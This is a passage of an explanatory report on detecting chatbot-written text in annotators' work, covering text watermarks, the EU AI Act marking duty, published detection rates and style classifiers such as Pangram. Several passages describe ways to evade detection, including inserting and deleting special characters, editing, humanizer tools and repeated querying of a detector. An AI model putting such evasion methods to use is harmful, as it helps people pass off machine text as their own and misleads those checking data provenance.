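The two companies that have compared these methods, Google and Meta, disagree about which is easier to detect. Google found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Aaronson's method, especially when entropy was low. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Meta's own watermark, which builds on Aaronson's, was easier to detect than SynthID-Text. But Google generally used 30 layers and a detector trained on examples, while Meta ran SynthID-Text with ten layers and a simpler statistical test. Each company's set-up may have favoured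 its own product.

### What the tests found

To test whether the watermark affects quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

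This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark. It's less informative about detection, because the live experiment didn't measure how often the detector caught Gemini's text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that no company has published such a figure for everyday use, so it tests Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

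Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: with the watermark, without it from the same random seed, and without it from a different seed. The third set showed how much answers vary without a watermark. By several automatic measures, the watermark changed the prose no more than a new seed did. For instance, a language model judging pairs of answers chose the watermarked one 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

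Detection was much weaker than one would expect from the 50:50 example. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the researchers detected 39% of watermarked answers at 200 tokens, and 59% (Gemma) and 56% (Llama) at 400 tokens. For most words in ordinary prose, the model evidently has far less choice than between two equally likely options.

On programming problems, detection was close to chance. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Code scored 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for full-length prose answers. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most code samples were also short, which makes a watermark harder to detect.

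These figures may be too low or too high for Gemini and Claude. The researchers used the plain average score, and Google reports that a trained detector does better. But Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce it further, so current commercial models could be harder to watermark than these two small models from 2024. Anthropic has not published its settings, so outsiders can't simply reproduce its system. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used specially designed prompts to try to detect Claude's watermark without the key, but the planned test was inconclusive.

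The earlier example of 10,000 submissions, 30% of them AI-written, gives a rough idea of what a 39% detection rate means. If every AI-written text were 200 tokens long and carried a watermark the checker could test for, the checker would find 1,170 of the 3,000 and wrongly flag 70 human texts. About 94% of the flags would be correct, but after removing the flagged texts, about 21% of the remaining submissions would still be AI-written.

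### Short reasons and factual answers

Many of the texts that annotators write are well under 200 tokens. NVIDIA asked annotators to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words, or roughly 13 to 67 tokens. In the one-layer example with two equally likely words throughout, watermarked justifications of that length would score between 0.9 and 2 standard errors above chance. The detector also doesn't have the prompt, so it can't recompute the seeds for the first few tokens of an answer, which matters when there are only 13. The watermark is more likely to be detectable in NVIDIA's longer critiques, of 50 to 250 words, and in demonstrations that run to several paragraphs.

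A checker can partly get around this by pooling one annotator's work. Twenty reasons of 20 tokens each contain 400 tokens. If a watermarked chatbot wrote all of them, the combined score in the example would be about 5 standard errors above chance, compared with 1.1 for a single reason. If the chatbot wrote only five, the combined score would be 1.25. Pooling would therefore work well against someone who uses a chatbot for everything but badly against occasional users, who made up most of the workers whose histories Sehgal and colleagues collected.

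The same five tokens always get the same score, so when a checker pools an annotator's texts, a stock phrase that happens to score high would count against the annotator every time it appears. Some projects require stock phrases. NVIDIA, for example, required each critique to open with one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated sequence only once, and a checker should do this across all of an annotator's texts.

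Factual writing has the other problem, low entropy. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. The same is true of much of what annotators write for benchmarks, such as a correct answer, a formula or the steps of a standard proof. It is also true of critiques that point out a factual error, although the sentences around the fact may leave more choice. A long answer may therefore contain only a modest number of tokens that are useful for detection.

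A text that doesn't trigger the detector could be written by a person, too short or too factual for the detector, or from a chatbot that uses a different watermark or none. A checker therefore learns almost nothing from finding no watermark in a one-sentence reason. Anthropic says its test can't confirm that a person wrote something.

Positive results are more useful, and an honest annotator's writing style shouldn't cause a false one. A watermark detector measures how well a text agrees with a key, which a human writer would match only by chance, whereas a style classifier may mistake plain or formulaic English for AI writing. As Nemecek and colleagues point out, the evidence that AI detectors discriminate against non-native speakers comes from style classifiers and doesn't directly carry over to watermarks.

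### Editing, translation and polishing

An annotator may also change a chatbot's text before submitting it. In SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. If the annotator replaces a share q of the tokens at scattered points, about (1 − q)⁵ of the scores survive. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the scores, which in the 50:50 example reduces the result for 200 tokens from 3.5 to about 2.1 standard errors. Replacing 20% leaves a third of the scores and reduces the result to about 1.2. Edits close together do less damage because they spoil some of the same scores.

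The number of preceding tokens is adjustable. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), a longer sequence makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to break. Anthropic expects its own watermark to survive light editing, at least partly, but not a complete rewrite. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be undetectable in text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed with other writing. On six older Claude models, the watermark may also be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness, though ordinary chat app users would not normally do this.

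The result is harder to interpret when the annotator wrote the original and used a model only to improve it. According to Anthropic, text that Claude has proofread may carry no detectable watermark, because Claude chose only a few of the words. If Claude translates the same text, the whole translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are still the annotator's.

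Polishing falls somewhere in between. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and colleagues had models rephrase existing texts while applying various watermarks. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote English Wikipedia passages with Aaronson's method at a fairly low level of randomness, the median p-value was about 0.015. Human text would score as high about 1.5% of the time, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would miss more than half of the rewritten passages, even though they were 400 to 600 tokens long. With more randomness, the median fell to about 0.00015, and the same test would have caught most passages. Larger models generally left weaker watermarks because they were more certain of their wording.

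A positive result therefore means only that Claude probably chose many of the words. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A project that bans language models could treat both as a breach, though it would miss most proofreading. A project that allows translation but forbids annotators to let a chatbot form their opinions can't enforce that rule with a watermark. Someone who wrote a careful critique in Portuguese and had Claude translate it could get the same score as someone who pasted in the task and copied the answer. Such a project could ask annotators to submit the original with the translation. A chatbot could write the original too, but the checker would at least have the text that the annotator claims as their own.

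## OpenAI's textGrain and the EU marking rule: whose text is marked and who can check it

A watermark can help a checker only if the annotator's chatbot applies one and the checker can test for it. Since August 2026, European Union law has pushed companies towards both. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer text generators in the EU to mark the text those systems generate. OpenAI, which had earlier decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text, announced a watermark called textGrain in October.

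### What the law and the Code of Practice require

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and to ensure that others can detect that the output is artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technology, cost and the type of content allow.

The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. A later regulation, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Most chatbots in use that summer were in this older group. The extension has now ended, so the duty covers both old and new systems.

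The law does not prescribe a method. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives more detail. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. Anthropic says the Code has around 190 signatories. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof.

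*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, requires only an invisible watermark for plain text because, unlike an image or a PDF, plain text can't carry signed information about its origin. The Code exempts "very short text" without defining it, but requires a watermark on text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), even though detection may be less reliable than in very long text.

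NVIDIA's preference justifications are well under that length limit, while some of its annotators' longer critiques are under it and others are over. The exemption may make little difference, because the software adds a watermark word by word, before anyone knows how long the answer will be. Anthropic, for example, applies its watermark to all text from supported models.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, but they may rely on their own tests until common benchmarks exist. A provider whose watermark is nearly undetectable in mathematical text could therefore comply if nobody knows how to do better.

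Providers may also choose to log their systems' output and check texts against the log, but this can't replace the watermark, and users must have control over what the provider stores. A log could work where a watermark fails, since an exact match on a 30-word sentence is good evidence even if the model had little choice of words. But a paraphrase would defeat a simple search.

None of this requires annotators to disclose anything. The Act's separate labelling rule covers deepfakes and AI-written text that someone publishes to inform the public without human review, and a critique sent to a data vendor is neither. Any ban on using a chatbot, and any line between acceptable and unacceptable help, has to come from the project's own rules. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the Act exempts text that a model has only proofread, but Claude's watermark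 can appear there anyway.

### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI had a text watermark well before the law required one. The Wall Street Journal revealed it in August 2024. According to TechSpot, the tool had by then been ready for about a year, and the company was still debating whether to release it. Search Engine Journal quoted internal documents describing it as "99.9% effective", but that figure means little without a text length and a false positive rate.

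OpenAI hesitated partly for technical reasons. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*, it said the watermark withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but not translation or rewording by another model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters from the output. If the detector computes its seeds from the preceding words, as Aaronson's method did, the deletions would make it compute the wrong seeds. OpenAI was also concerned that watermarking might disproportionately affect some groups.

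There were commercial reasons too. Willison (2024) quotes two surveys that OpenAI carried out in April 2023. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users expected it to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because anyone determined to cheat could switch to another company's model.

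A law that binds every provider weakens this argument, because rivals must mark their chatbots' text too. But the law applies only in the EU, and ChatGPT watermarks text by default only there. OpenAI says it started there to learn from real-world use, although the competitive concern would lead to the same policy.

### How textGrain's entropy budget works

In Aaronson's method, which statisticians call Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding words settle the next word completely. textGrain leaves some of the choice to ordinary chance, and a setting called the entropy budget determines how much. It chooses each token as follows:

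1. From the key and the preceding tokens, the software sorts the vocabulary into blocks. It then draws a table of random scores with one row for each block and several columns.
2. For each column, it raises the probability of blocks that score well there and lowers the others. The changes cancel out across the columns, so on average every token keeps the probability the model gave it.
3. The budget limits these changes. The key may remove only a set fraction of the entropy that the model had at that point.
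4. The key selects one column, and the software draws the token from that column's probabilities using fresh random numbers.

If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the choice between them has an entropy of one bit. If the two words are in different blocks and the table has two columns, a budget of one fifth lets the software make "overcast" about 76% likely in one column and 24% likely in the other. A budget of one half allows a split of about 89% to 11%. With a budget of zero, the columns are identical and there is no watermark. A larger budget makes the text easier to detect but makes repeated answers more alike.

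The detector recomputes the table and the column for each token, looks up the score of the token's block, and adds up the evidence over the whole text. Like SynthID-Text's detector, it needs the key but not the model.

### What OpenAI's detector finds

OpenAI published detection rates for a target false positive rate of 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where wording is less flexible. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and warns that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

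Psychology is a favourable subject for a watermark, and probably close to what an annotator writes when explaining why one piece of advice is kinder or clearer than another. A critique of a proof would be more like the mathematics passages. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts, and NVIDIA's preference justifications run from roughly 13 to 67 tokens. If the signal grows with the square root of the length, as in the previous section's one-layer example, an 80% detection rate at 200 tokens implies about 31% at 67 tokens and 6% at 13. The same rule predicts 98% at 400 tokens, slightly more than OpenAI found, so it is only a rough guide.

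OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or exceeded the other watermarks it tested, including SynthID-Text. In *TextSeal2*, Meta's researchers (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) compared several watermarks on answers from an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, at settings that kept the answers equally varied. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 89% of 200-token answers marked with textGrain and the same share of those marked with SynthID-Text. Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39% for SynthID-Text on Gemma, even though Meta's threshold was stricter. Detection evidently depends heavily on the model, its settings and the questions.

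Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces. When Meta turned it on, detection dropped to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding raised detection to 84%, but each round then produced about 5% fewer tokens. Meta's new watermark, TextSeal2, reached 89% without that loss. Meta was testing its own product against its rivals', but the drop suggests that detection rates measured without speculative decoding may be too high for chatbots that use it.

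### What editing does to the signal

After a quarter of the words were changed, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in only 17% of passages. This steep a fall is plausible because replacing one word can spoil several scores, as it can in SynthID-Text.

Scattered changes damage the watermark more than a rewritten opening paragraph does, so the 17% figure doesn't apply to all text that is one-quarter edited. Annotators can also weaken the watermark unintentionally. *EntroBench* (2026), a benchmark for text watermarks, found that common user actions that aren't meant to evade detection can weaken the signal substantially.

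Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compare textGrain mathematically with Gumbel-max. They treat an edited text as a mixture in which a share ε of the tokens still depends on the key and the rest do not. A second quantity, Δ, is the probability that the model chooses anything other than its likeliest token, so it is small when the model has little choice. Leaving out constant factors, their results imply that reliable detection needs a text much longer than

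textGrain: 1 / (ε² × Δ²)

Gumbel-max: 1 / (ε² × Δ)

If editing halves the share of surviving tokens, both watermarks need about four times as much text to be detected. If the model's freedom of choice (entropy) halves, textGrain again needs four times as much, but Gumbel-max needs only twice as much. textGrain's disadvantage therefore comes from low entropy, and editing weakens its signal further. This would matter more for an edited proof than for an edited opinion, because a proof gives the model less choice of wording.

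The cause is textGrain's fixed number of columns. With two columns, the key can at most double a token's probability, so even a rare token provides limited evidence. In Gumbel-max, a token with a 1% chance is usually chosen only if its random number is extremely high, so its appearance is strong evidence of the key. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that adding columns as the text gets longer can make textGrain easier to detect if the entropy budget is large enough. They also construct another watermark that stays within the same budget and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not, which shows that the budget isn't the cause.

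A better detector can only partly compensate. With a fixed number of columns and enough text, adding up the scores works wherever any test could. But Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the share of marked texts it misses falls more slowly than necessary as texts get longer, and they propose a more efficient test. These results concern very long texts, so they can't be used to predict the detection rate for a 200-token critique.

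### Whose text carries a mark

Anthropic's watermarking has the broadest coverage. By early December 2026, its list of models with text watermarks had 19 entries, including several released before the law took effect. The watermark applies worldwide, whether people use Claude through Anthropic's own products or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region and that it may change its approach later.

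*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the textGrain watermark would reach eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, on free and paid plans, over the weeks after 5 October. Timewell (2026) could not confirm by 6 November that it had reached individual users. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text does not carry the watermark by default. An annotator in Lisbon and one in Nairobi could therefore both submit ChatGPT's answers to the same task, with only the Lisbon answer carrying a watermark that someone can test for.

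Many people also use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, which connect to the models through a programming interface (API). The watermark is off by default for API customers, but those in any country can turn it on for selected models. A company that offers such an app in the EU has its own duty under Article 50(2), while one that serves only other markets has little reason to turn it on.

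Google used SynthID-Text in Gemini before the law applied, as Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out in response to the complaints about Claude. Meta has released the code for its TextSeal watermark for others to use, but some of Meta's own chatbots may not apply it. Mistral, the French developer, has the same legal duty for the chatbot it offers in the EU, but a checker can't tell from that duty what mark to look for or who holds the key.

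Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to cover. Whoever runs the model also controls the software that draws each token, and therefore whether the text is watermarked. The Code encourages developers to build watermarking into the model itself, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would make compliance easier for companies that want to comply. But an annotator who runs a model on a home computer can leave the watermark out.

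Switching chatbots is easy and takes no technical skill. Most of the ChatGPT users whom Sehgal and colleagues studied also used other chatbots. If annotators learn that a project tests for one company's watermark, some will use another company's model, so coverage may fall below the level measured before testing began.

### Who can run a detector

Each provider's key detects only that provider's watermark. OpenAI's detector won't detect the watermark in text from Anthropic's Claude, for example, so a checker needs access to a separate detector for each provider whose text might be in the data.

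The Code generally requires providers to offer detection free of charge, and to make it available to the public if the public may see the content. Because detection results for watermarks in plain text can be misleading, providers may restrict those detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need until more reliable methods become standard. The experts named in the Code include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational and research organisations, and civil society groups.

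OpenAI and Anthropic both use this exception. According to *Content provenance*, OpenAI limits text checks to approved organisations, "including AI research and academic institutions", and decides each application individually. Its detector reports whether it found an OpenAI watermark, but doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups like those in the Code, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act.

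A university team that collects preferences from crowd workers should have a good case under either scheme. A commercial data vendor has an obvious need but a weaker case, because the Code's list of experts doesn't mention vendors, although the list gives only examples. Anthropic's route for businesses doesn't seem to fit either, since a vendor screening its annotators is looking for Claude text that other people generated.

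A rival lab could argue that it is an AI research institution, which is one of the examples OpenAI gives. But OpenAI would have to decide whether to help a rival clean its training data, and the Code does not clearly oblige OpenAI to agree. The rival might also hesitate, because it would have to send its annotators' unpublished work to OpenAI. The Code offers some protection by requiring a provider that tests uploaded text to delete it immediately afterwards and to use it only for detection and closely related purposes such as security.

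Developers are best placed to detect their own models' text because they already hold the watermark keys. Anthropic could test its contractors' work for Claude text wherever those contractors live. OpenAI could do the same for ChatGPT text, but only in places where ChatGPT adds the watermark, which leaves out most of the world.

The Code requires a provider that replaces its detector to ensure that the new one finds older marks. A vendor that keeps the original submissions it collects now could therefore test them later if access to the detector widens, although by then the data may already have been used to train a model.

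### What partial coverage leaves in the data

In the running example, 3,000 of the 10,000 submissions are AI-written. Suppose that every text is 200 tokens long, that the detector catches 80% of marked text, as in OpenAI's psychology test, and that it wrongly flags 1% of human text. If only a third of the AI-written texts carry a mark that the checker can test for, the detector finds 800 of the 3,000 and also flags 70 human texts. Of the remaining 9,130 submissions, 2,200, or about 24%, are AI-written.

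Editing can leave as much AI-written text undetected as poor coverage does. If all the AI-written texts carry a testable mark but editing has lowered the detection rate to 17%, the checker finds 510 of them, and about 26% of the remaining data is still AI-written.

| AI-written texts with a testable mark | Detection rate for marked text | AI-written texts found | Share of flags that are correct | AI-written share of what remains |
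|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 2,400 | 97% | 8% |
| One third | 80% | 800 | 92% | 24% |
| All | 17% | 510 | 88% | 26% |
| One third | 17% | 170 | 71% | 29% |

In the last row, the check barely changes the data, 30% of which was AI-written to begin with. It would remove 170 AI-written texts and 70 human ones. Improving the detector wouldn't help much while only a third of the AI-written texts are marked. Even a test that caught every marked text would find only 1,000 and leave about 22% of the remaining data AI-written.

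The figure of one third is only an illustration. The real figure depends on where the annotators live, which chatbots they use and which detectors the checker can obtain. It is zero for a vendor that has no access to any detector, no matter how many companies watermark their text.

### The case for a shared detector

If every provider marked its text and one service could test for all the marks, annotators would gain nothing by switching between commercial chatbots, and vendors wouldn't have to apply to their clients' competitors one by one. Aaronson was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools, according to *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026).

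A shared service could also control the combined error rate. A checker who ran three independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would wrongly flag about 3% of human texts, or 208 of the 7,000 in the example instead of 70. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.33%. That would reduce detection of a marked 200-token text from 80% to about 68%, by the same rough calculation used for short texts. This is a small loss for wider coverage, but a vendor that added up the flags from several companies might not realise it had tripled its false accusations.

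The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way of sending a text to the right detector, add a publicly readable signpost to their output that identifies which detector to use, run a joint detector that other signatories may join, or propose something comparable. These options mainly help with finding the right detector. A vendor could learn from a signpost that a critique probably came from Anthropic or OpenAI, but would still need permission to run the full test.

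Providers have reasons to be careful about opening their detectors to the public. OpenAI cites the risk of false positives and missed watermarks, and a teacher or employer who checks a single short text could easily read too much into the result. An open detector would also help people evade detection. An annotator could submit a chatbot's answer, change a few words and try again until the flag disappeared. OpenAI prohibits repeated queries to its public image and audio checker that are aimed at removing or evading a watermark, but such a rule is hard to enforce against someone who tests only one paragraph a day.

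Misreading results is less of a worry with data vendors than with the general public, because a vendor can combine evidence from many texts by the same annotator, set a strict threshold and ask for an explanation before acting. But the vendor may also decide whether the annotator keeps their job, so a provider could reasonably require those safeguards as a condition of access.

Meta's TextSeal2 offers a technical compromise by combining two secret keys into one watermark. The provider can publish one key and keep the other private. Anyone could run a weaker test with the public key, while the provider or an approved expert would use both keys for the full test. By a rough calculation, the public test would need about twice as much text for the same confidence, so it would be poorly suited to short reasons but might be useful for long critiques or an annotator's combined work. Annotators could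 run the public test on their own text, but passing it wouldn't guarantee passing the full test.

For now, a vendor without access must use methods that need no key, such as style classifiers. Bontcheva and colleagues make these an optional extra for providers because the technology was not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the law's requirements.

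## Style classifiers: how accurate Pangram and its rivals are on the kind of text annotators write

A data vendor can run a style classifier on anything an annotator types, without help from the chatbot's developer. Pangram has usually done best among commercial classifiers in independent tests. It almost never flags full paragraphs that people wrote, and it catches nearly all text pasted straight from a chatbot. It does much worse on mathematical proofs and on text that a chatbot has only edited. Few tests cover the one-sentence reasons that annotators often write.

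### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

The older kind of detector runs a text through a language model and measures how predictable the words are. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text looks machine-written. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gave the T words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

A text in which every word had a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10; at one in fifty, it is 50. The detector flags texts whose perplexity falls below a threshold. Binoculars, a free detector of this type, first divides the perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one language model's predictions for the same text are according to another model. This adjusts for unusual subjects, where anybody's words would be hard to predict.

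Human writing can be predictable too. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) points out that these detectors mistake the Declaration of Independence for AI writing because language models were trained on it.

Pangram is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns the difference from examples of human and AI writing. Pangram Labs, where Emi and Spero work, built the 2024 version as follows:

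1. The company gathered about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, among them reviews, books, news articles and student essays.
2. For a sample of these, it had a language model write a "mirror", a text on the same subject and of about the same length. If the original was a four-star review of a café, the prompt asked for a four-star review of that café.
3. It trained the network to tell the originals from the mirrors.
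4. It ran the network on the large pool of human documents. Every flag there was a mistake, so the company added a sample of the wrongly flagged documents to the training set, each with a new mirror, and trained again. It repeated this until the results stopped improving.

The mirrors keep the network from relying on subject or length. The Mechanical Turk researchers took a similar approach when they had ChatGPT summarise the same abstracts as their workers. The fourth step matters because most examples are easy, and adding more at random had stopped helping, with accuracy still below 98% after a million examples. Retraining on the mistakes lowered the false positive rate on human documents outside the training set from 2.29% to 0.02%.

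The false positive rate can be higher for kinds of text missing from the classifier's training data. When Emi and Spero left all email out of training, their classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in the archive of the energy company Enron. Their list of training material includes reviews and answers to questions but no critiques of chatbot answers, so the advertised rate may not apply to those critiques.

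Detectors can also miss text from new chatbots. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and released an update. Pangram 4 followed in July. The *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI texts.

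### Tests on ordinary text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is an early independent audit of the commercial products. It compared 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 (news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review) with a matching set from each of four chatbot models. With the threshold in the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI ones. A free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, flagged 95% of the human passages.

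Epoch AI, a research group, repeated the exercise in June 2026 with newer models and passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. When the models worked from a short, plain prompt, Pangram caught all 297 AI passages and GPTZero missed two. When the models were shown five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% and GPTZero 11%, and both missed about a quarter of the scientific writing. An annotator could do the same with a few samples of their own work, though it takes more effort than pasting in the task.

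Larger collections of human text confirm the low false positive rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. The free version of Pangram did far worse. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human text in a standard test set, it flagged 4.5% of old web pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A vendor that uses a free detector should therefore measure the false positive rate on its own kind of text, such as critiques that annotators write under supervision.

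General-purpose chatbots have also become good detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 36,427 documents from public test sets, without giving them any examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs. At list prices, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

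Some of these models can also identify which company's chatbot wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so a vendor would know which company to ask for a watermark check. The models also give reasons for their verdicts, but these can be plausible and still wrong. Opus 5.5 sometimes classified a text as human on the grounds that a date in it came before chatbots existed. When it gave this reason for texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

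### One-sentence reasons

NVIDIA's annotators justified their preferences in 10 to 50 words. Most detectors have a recommended minimum text length. Pangram's one-in-24,000 figure applies to long English texts in complete sentences, according to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026).

Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately, with about 160 written by people and about 160 by each model. Across all genres, their published rates imply that Pangram missed about 1.7% of the AI passages and wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the human ones, while GPTZero missed about 9.5% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. These results are surprisingly good for so little text. But the samples were small and consisted mostly of reviews and blog posts, which give a writer more freedom than explaining a preference for answer A over answer B.

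Even if the rates held for annotators, the higher false positive rate would make a much larger share of accusations wrong when cheating is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific. A detector that catches 98% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.02% of human texts would correctly flag 98 submissions and wrongly flag about two. With a false positive rate of 1.2%, it would wrongly flag about 119, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

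### Proofs and edited text

*SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 detected only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs. Mathematics restricts wording, which weakens watermarks and probably hides a model's style as well. A vendor that buys benchmark solutions therefore can't rely on either watermarks or style classifiers to catch what the other misses.

Results for edited text depend on how much the chatbot changed. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It labelled 26% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts fully human, depending on the field, and the rate also varied strongly with the model used. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) looked at abstracts that a model had only lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–2015 and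 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

Whether a flag on a lightly edited text is an error depends on the project's rules. Newer versions of Pangram estimate how much AI editing a text has had, and return "mixed" or "AI-assisted" labels as well as "AI" and "human". The intermediate labels are less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among essays that Pangram and GPTZero labelled "AI", but many more when "mixed" also counted as AI use.

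Some annotators run chatbot text through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites it to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas tested one called StealthGPT, Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, while GPTZero missed between a quarter and three-quarters. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, however, humanizing got over 96% of AI rewrites past both detectors. The two studies used different texts and different versions of the detectors, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often an annotator could evade detection with a current humanizer.

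An annotator may also take only the ideas from a chatbot, for instance by asking it which answer is better and then explaining the choice in their own words. A style classifier should label the explanation human, because the annotator wrote it. Desai and colleagues asked their models to judge separately who had come up with the ideas in stories that people had written from a model's outline. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The sample was small, and a story contains many more ideas than a 30-word explanation.

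### Readers who know what chatbots sound like

Many of the researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed had recognized chatbot text from how it read. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people can do this. They paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them AI-written, and to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each one and explain why.

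Four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than guess, and confidently flagged about half of the human articles as AI-written. Five readers who often did use them for writing did much better. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or produced with a humanizing prompt. They noticed words common in chatbot writing, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

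The vote was far more accurate than a typical expert, who on average caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged nearly 6% of the human ones. A single project manager relying on their own judgment would therefore accuse many more honest people than Pangram would. One expert caught almost none of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, because informal touches in the writing misled them. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 per text, which can be as much as the annotation itself, so a panel is better suited to reviewing disputed cases than to screening everything.

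### Non-native writers and the cost of a wrong flag

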